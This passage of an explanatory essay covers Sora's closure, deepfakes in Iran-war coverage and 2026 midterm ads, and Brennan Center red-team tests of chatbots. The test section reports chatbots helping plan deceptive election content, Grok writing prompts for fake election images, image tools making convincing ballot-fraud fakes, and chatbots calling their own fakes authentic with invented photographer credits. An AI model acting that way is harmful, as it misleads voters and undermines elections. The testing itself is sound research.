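Later reporting supports his account of the motive. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), OpenAI released Sora to capture attention and potentially advertising money. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that Altman later said he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and had once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday.

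Sora passed a million downloads in less than a week, but by January 2026 it had dropped out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*. OpenAI announced on 24 March that it would close Sora, which became unavailable on 26 April. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that the company planned to end developers' access to the model on 24 September.

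In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson cited growing demand for computing power, rather than deepfakes, as the reason for the shutdown. The spokesperson said the Sora team would work on simulations for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also putting business products ahead of experiments. Civil society groups complained that people harmed by Sora videos still had no redress.

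Sora may return as a professional tool. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported on talks with a start-up that makes AI video for film-makers. Its founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles, according to a Chinese account of the report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). The start-up would adapt and sell Sora, a much smaller business than the advertising-funded feed Read had described. xAI and Google kept developing their own video generators, so closing Sora did little to reduce the supply of realistic fakes.

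## The March 2026 broadcast on the Iran war, and the 2026 midterm elections

On 25 March 2026, the day after OpenAI announced it would close Sora, Madrigal hosted a Forum hour on how AI and social media were distorting coverage of the war in Iran. His guests were Kyle Chayka, a staff writer at The New Yorker; Tiffany Hsu, who covers disinformation for The New York Times; and Drew Harwell, a technology reporter at The Washington Post.

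Madrigal began by wondering whether "some sort of physical law" limits how much people can understand about a big event, according to KQED's transcript. Far more raw information about the war was reaching the public than in earlier conflicts, but he felt people got no more meaning from it than they would have from six inches of newspaper reporting in 1944. He thought the mass of real and fake material was also distracting people from the war and distorting their picture of it.

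This was an impression, and professional investigators' experience supports only part of it. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch said in Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) that fakes had not fundamentally changed how his team examines possible war crimes, but had slowed the work down. If he is right, people can still find out what happened, but it takes longer.

Chayka had first seen the war through influencers in Dubai, who filmed missiles passing over expensive hotels. He called such footage improvised "and yet so densely documented", because anyone with a phone could film. Hsu's main point was that several kinds of footage were confusing viewers at once, some wholly AI-generated, some real but altered with AI, and some genuine but wrongly called AI.

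Harwell described videos the White House was posting about the war, which mixed real footage of missile strikes with clips from *Call of Duty*, *Top Gun* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*. He said the videos were getting the attention their makers wanted, but veterans and bereaved military families had told him they were horrified. Madrigal thought the editing made it harder to imagine the war as real. That harm can occur even when viewers know which clips are fictional.

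### Netanyahu's sixth finger

Madrigal asked Hsu about a story she had recently reported. After Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave a press conference, people on social media thought a clip showed six fingers on his hand. They concluded that the video was fake and that Netanyahu must therefore be dead. Hsu said extra fingers had been a sign of AI perhaps two years earlier, but generators had since improved.

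A couple of days later, Netanyahu went to a café on the outskirts of Jerusalem and filmed himself ordering coffee and holding up his hands so that viewers could count his fingers. The café posted photographs of the visit. Hsu thought this would once have settled the matter, but people said the café video was AI-generated too. Others then made videos that put Iran's new leader, or Elvis, in the same café to prove that someone could have faked Netanyahu's visit. Madrigal agreed that this was possible.

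It was true, but it was not evidence that anyone had faked the visit. The café's photographs were evidence that the visit had happened, and the doubters had nothing comparable. Their original test was also useless by then, because it had flagged a real video as fake and would have passed any competent fake.

The liar's dividend usually helps a politician escape genuine evidence. In this case, it helped anyone who wanted people to think Netanyahu was dead, even though he had genuine evidence that he was alive. The rumour suggests that video may be getting easier to discredit with false denials than it was in the 2024 survey experiments, although posts from a vocal group don't show how many people believed the rumour.

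In the same war, a strike killed more than a hundred girls at a school in Minab, Iran. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told the Reuters Institute that opposition media and Iranians abroad had dismissed images of the casualties as AI-generated or recycled, with remarks such as "the lighting is too good". Their claims spread widely before investigators confirmed that the images were authentic.

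### Synthetic candidates in the midterms

The Forum hour was about the Iran war, and nobody in the published part of the transcript discussed voting. Madrigal is not known to have hosted an hour on AI and the November 2026 midterms. But Hsu was already reporting on AI in campaign advertising, where similar problems had appeared.

In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, released a video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas. It showed him reading his own years-old social media posts aloud, though he never recorded the reading. The words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny capitals in the bottom right corner, where many voters might miss them (The American Prospect, 2026). Hsu noted in The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* that the committee had used a deepfake of Chuck Schumer,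 the Democratic leader in the Senate, the previous October.

The Talarico video is harder to judge than the New Hampshire robocall. A fact-checker who compared the script with Talarico's posts might find nothing wrong. But AI added the performance, and a viewer who missed the label would think Talarico had recently chosen to repeat the posts on camera.

Two more deepfakes of Talarico followed. The political action committee Citizens for Sanity paid six figures for an ad campaign that showed him wearing a dress and singing a parody of "Favorite Things", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, released a realistic ad in which a fake Talarico spoke about biological sex, God and Christianity. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* reported that the ad was based on real remarks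 but changed some of the wording and sometimes removed the context. The ad could therefore mislead even viewers who knew that the speaker was fake.

No federal law governs AI in elections. Twenty-six states had laws on political deepfakes by December 2025, mostly requiring disclosure or barring distribution just before a vote, but Hsu called it debatable whether they had any real force. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign's AI advertisement for lacking the required label, and the Republican answered that it was satire, much as Kohls had defended his Harris parody.

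In October 2025, Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that one side would do most of the AI campaigning and said that Republicans looked readiest to do so. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found that campaigns had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated advertisements by mid-October 2026. The forecast held up, as Republican groups accounted for about 80 per cent of the messages (Amos, 2026, *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising*).

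The Washington Examiner said in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. California's campaigns used it in more varied ways. Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman, and Steve Hilton, the Republican candidate for governor, appeared as a gladiator. Hilton also posted an AI picture of his rival Xavier Becerra in bed in a red robe with a box of "Fraudy Loops" cereal. Hardly anyone could have mistaken these for news footage.

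A mailer in a school board race near San Diego was more realistic. It showed a male candidate behind a desk and his female opponent working at a bake sale that never took place. She called the image sexist. Voters could have learned from a label under California's surviving disclosure law that AI had made the picture, but the label would not have addressed her complaint.

Much less is known about whether any of this changed votes. Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, reported in September that it remained unclear whether the ads would bring voters out. Hilton lost to Becerra, but California is heavily Democratic, so a Republican's defeat there is little evidence of how his gladiator video affected voters. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thought Paxton might have hurt himself, because voters on both left and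 right distrust AI. She suggested he would have done better to use Talarico's quotations on their own.

### The Brennan Center's tests of chatbots

Voters could also encounter AI by asking a chatbot about the election. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether popular chatbots and other AI tools would resist false claims about elections, refuse to make fake evidence for those claims, and recognise such fakes afterwards.

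In the first test, the researchers used the biographies and social media feeds of election deniers to pose as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories. They put false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity's Sonar. All six chatbots rejected the claims every time, even when pressed, Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

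Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, had expected worse because chatbots tend to agree with their users. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the chatbots often praised the user's patriotism while disputing the theory. He thought this might persuade suspicious people better than blunt contradiction.

The details were much less reliable. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error, and one in three had broken links or misleading citations. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker would not rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Norden said many of the broken links led to government pages the Trump administration had taken down.

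Other tests found a similar pattern. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), no model affirmed more than 4 per cent of misleading claims, though Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22 per cent of them and Gemini to 18 per cent. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that a study by Forum AI, which has no connection with the KQED programme, found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections.

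The chatbots may be less resistant to new rumours, because a claim about something that happened this morning lacks the years of published rebuttals that familiar conspiracy theories have. Norden answered that new rumours mostly reuse old themes, such as ballots that turn up after the polls close. Existing rebuttals can help with those themes, but a voter asking about a particular polling place still needs facts about that place.

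The results for fake evidence were worse. All the chatbots helped the researchers plan how to make deceptive content convincing. Most then refused to write a hundred instructions for an image generator, but Grok wrote them, and its output in one test included the sentence "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." Every image, video or audio tool the researchers tried produced some convincing fakes. These included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive.

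The researchers repeated the image tests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reported real safety improvements at only one of the six companies. ChatGPT now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons instead of the realistic pictures it had sometimes made. But Gemini had stopped visibly watermarking its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

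In the last test, the researchers showed chatbots the fakes and asked whether the images were authentic. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves. According to Norden, some said the pictures showed real events and credited real photographers.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires large AI providers to embed data in their images that identifies them as AI-generated, and to offer the public free detection tools. Unlike the 2024 election laws, it puts duties on the companies that generate images instead of on the people or platforms that spread them. But Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) found that most chatbots did not check for the embedded data.

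Gemini was the exception. Norden said it had begun to read the data and had become more cautious, telling users when it found none and advising them to check elsewhere. But the law does not require companies to use a common format, so one company's tool may not detect another's images. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* tested thirteen companies' tools and concluded that they needed improvement.

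### Advice to voters

The oldest advice is to look for visual flaws, but the Netanyahu rumour shows how unreliable that can become, and the detection experiments also give little reason to rely on it. Laura Zommer, who runs the Spanish-language fact-checking network Factchequeado, still tells voters to train their eyes, but adds that they shouldn't fully trust their own ability. Her advice is sensible because an obvious flaw is a reason to check further, though neither a flaw nor the lack of one proves whether a picture is real.

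Based on the Brennan Center's evidence, a voter who asks a chatbot whether voting machines are rigged will probably get a generally sound answer that contains a mistake. If the voter instead uploads a suspicious picture of a ballot box, the chatbot's answer will probably be wrong.

Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that chatbots were accurate about 92 to 95 per cent of the time on questions about when, where and how to vote. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that they did worse in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Even a 5 per cent error rate is too high when voters can get the right polling place from their local election office. Few people seem to have been exposed to these errors, since only 8 per cent of American adults told Pew that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

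Specialised detection software can also mistake authentic images for AI-generated ones. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five tools on authentic images. Together the tools wrongly identified about 13 per cent of the images as AI-generated, and one tool did so 40 per cent of the time. Anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine photograph could try several tools and publish only the result that suits them.

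Norden and most of the other experts advised voters to pause before sharing a startling clip, check it with official election websites or independent fact-checkers, and be especially wary of scandals that surface just before election day. Checking other sources is the best of the advice, because it doesn't depend on how good the fakes are. But it takes time, which a voter may not have the night before an election. It also works only for people willing to accept the answer, and Netanyahu's doubters rejected the café's photographs.

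### Whether false doubt is the greater harm

Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told Axios that he worries more about dishonest people dismissing real evidence as another deepfake than about people believing fakes. The Minab images support his view, as does a case in The American Prospect, in which people dismissed as fake the genuine videos of Alex Pretti confronting immigration officers days before his fatal encounter with them in Minneapolis.

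Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, described a different harm in the same Axios report. Voters who see a public figure doing something bad may keep negative feelings about that person even if they know the video is synthetic. This would explain why a campaign might pay for an advertisement it openly labels as AI. It is a plausible explanation of the Talarico videos, though nobody has shown that they worked this way.

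Both harms can occur together, and the 2026 evidence doesn't show which is larger. The clearest cases of people doubting real images came from the war and from policing, where such doubt can hide a death. O'Connor's concern fits the midterm advertising better, because much of it was labelled or plainly unreal.

The two views have different implications for labels. A larger notice on the Republican committee's video would have made it harder to mistake for a real recording, but might not have removed the bad impression of Talarico. Labels could also add to the doubt that worries Persily if the suspicion Wolf and colleagues found in their experiment carries over to political video.
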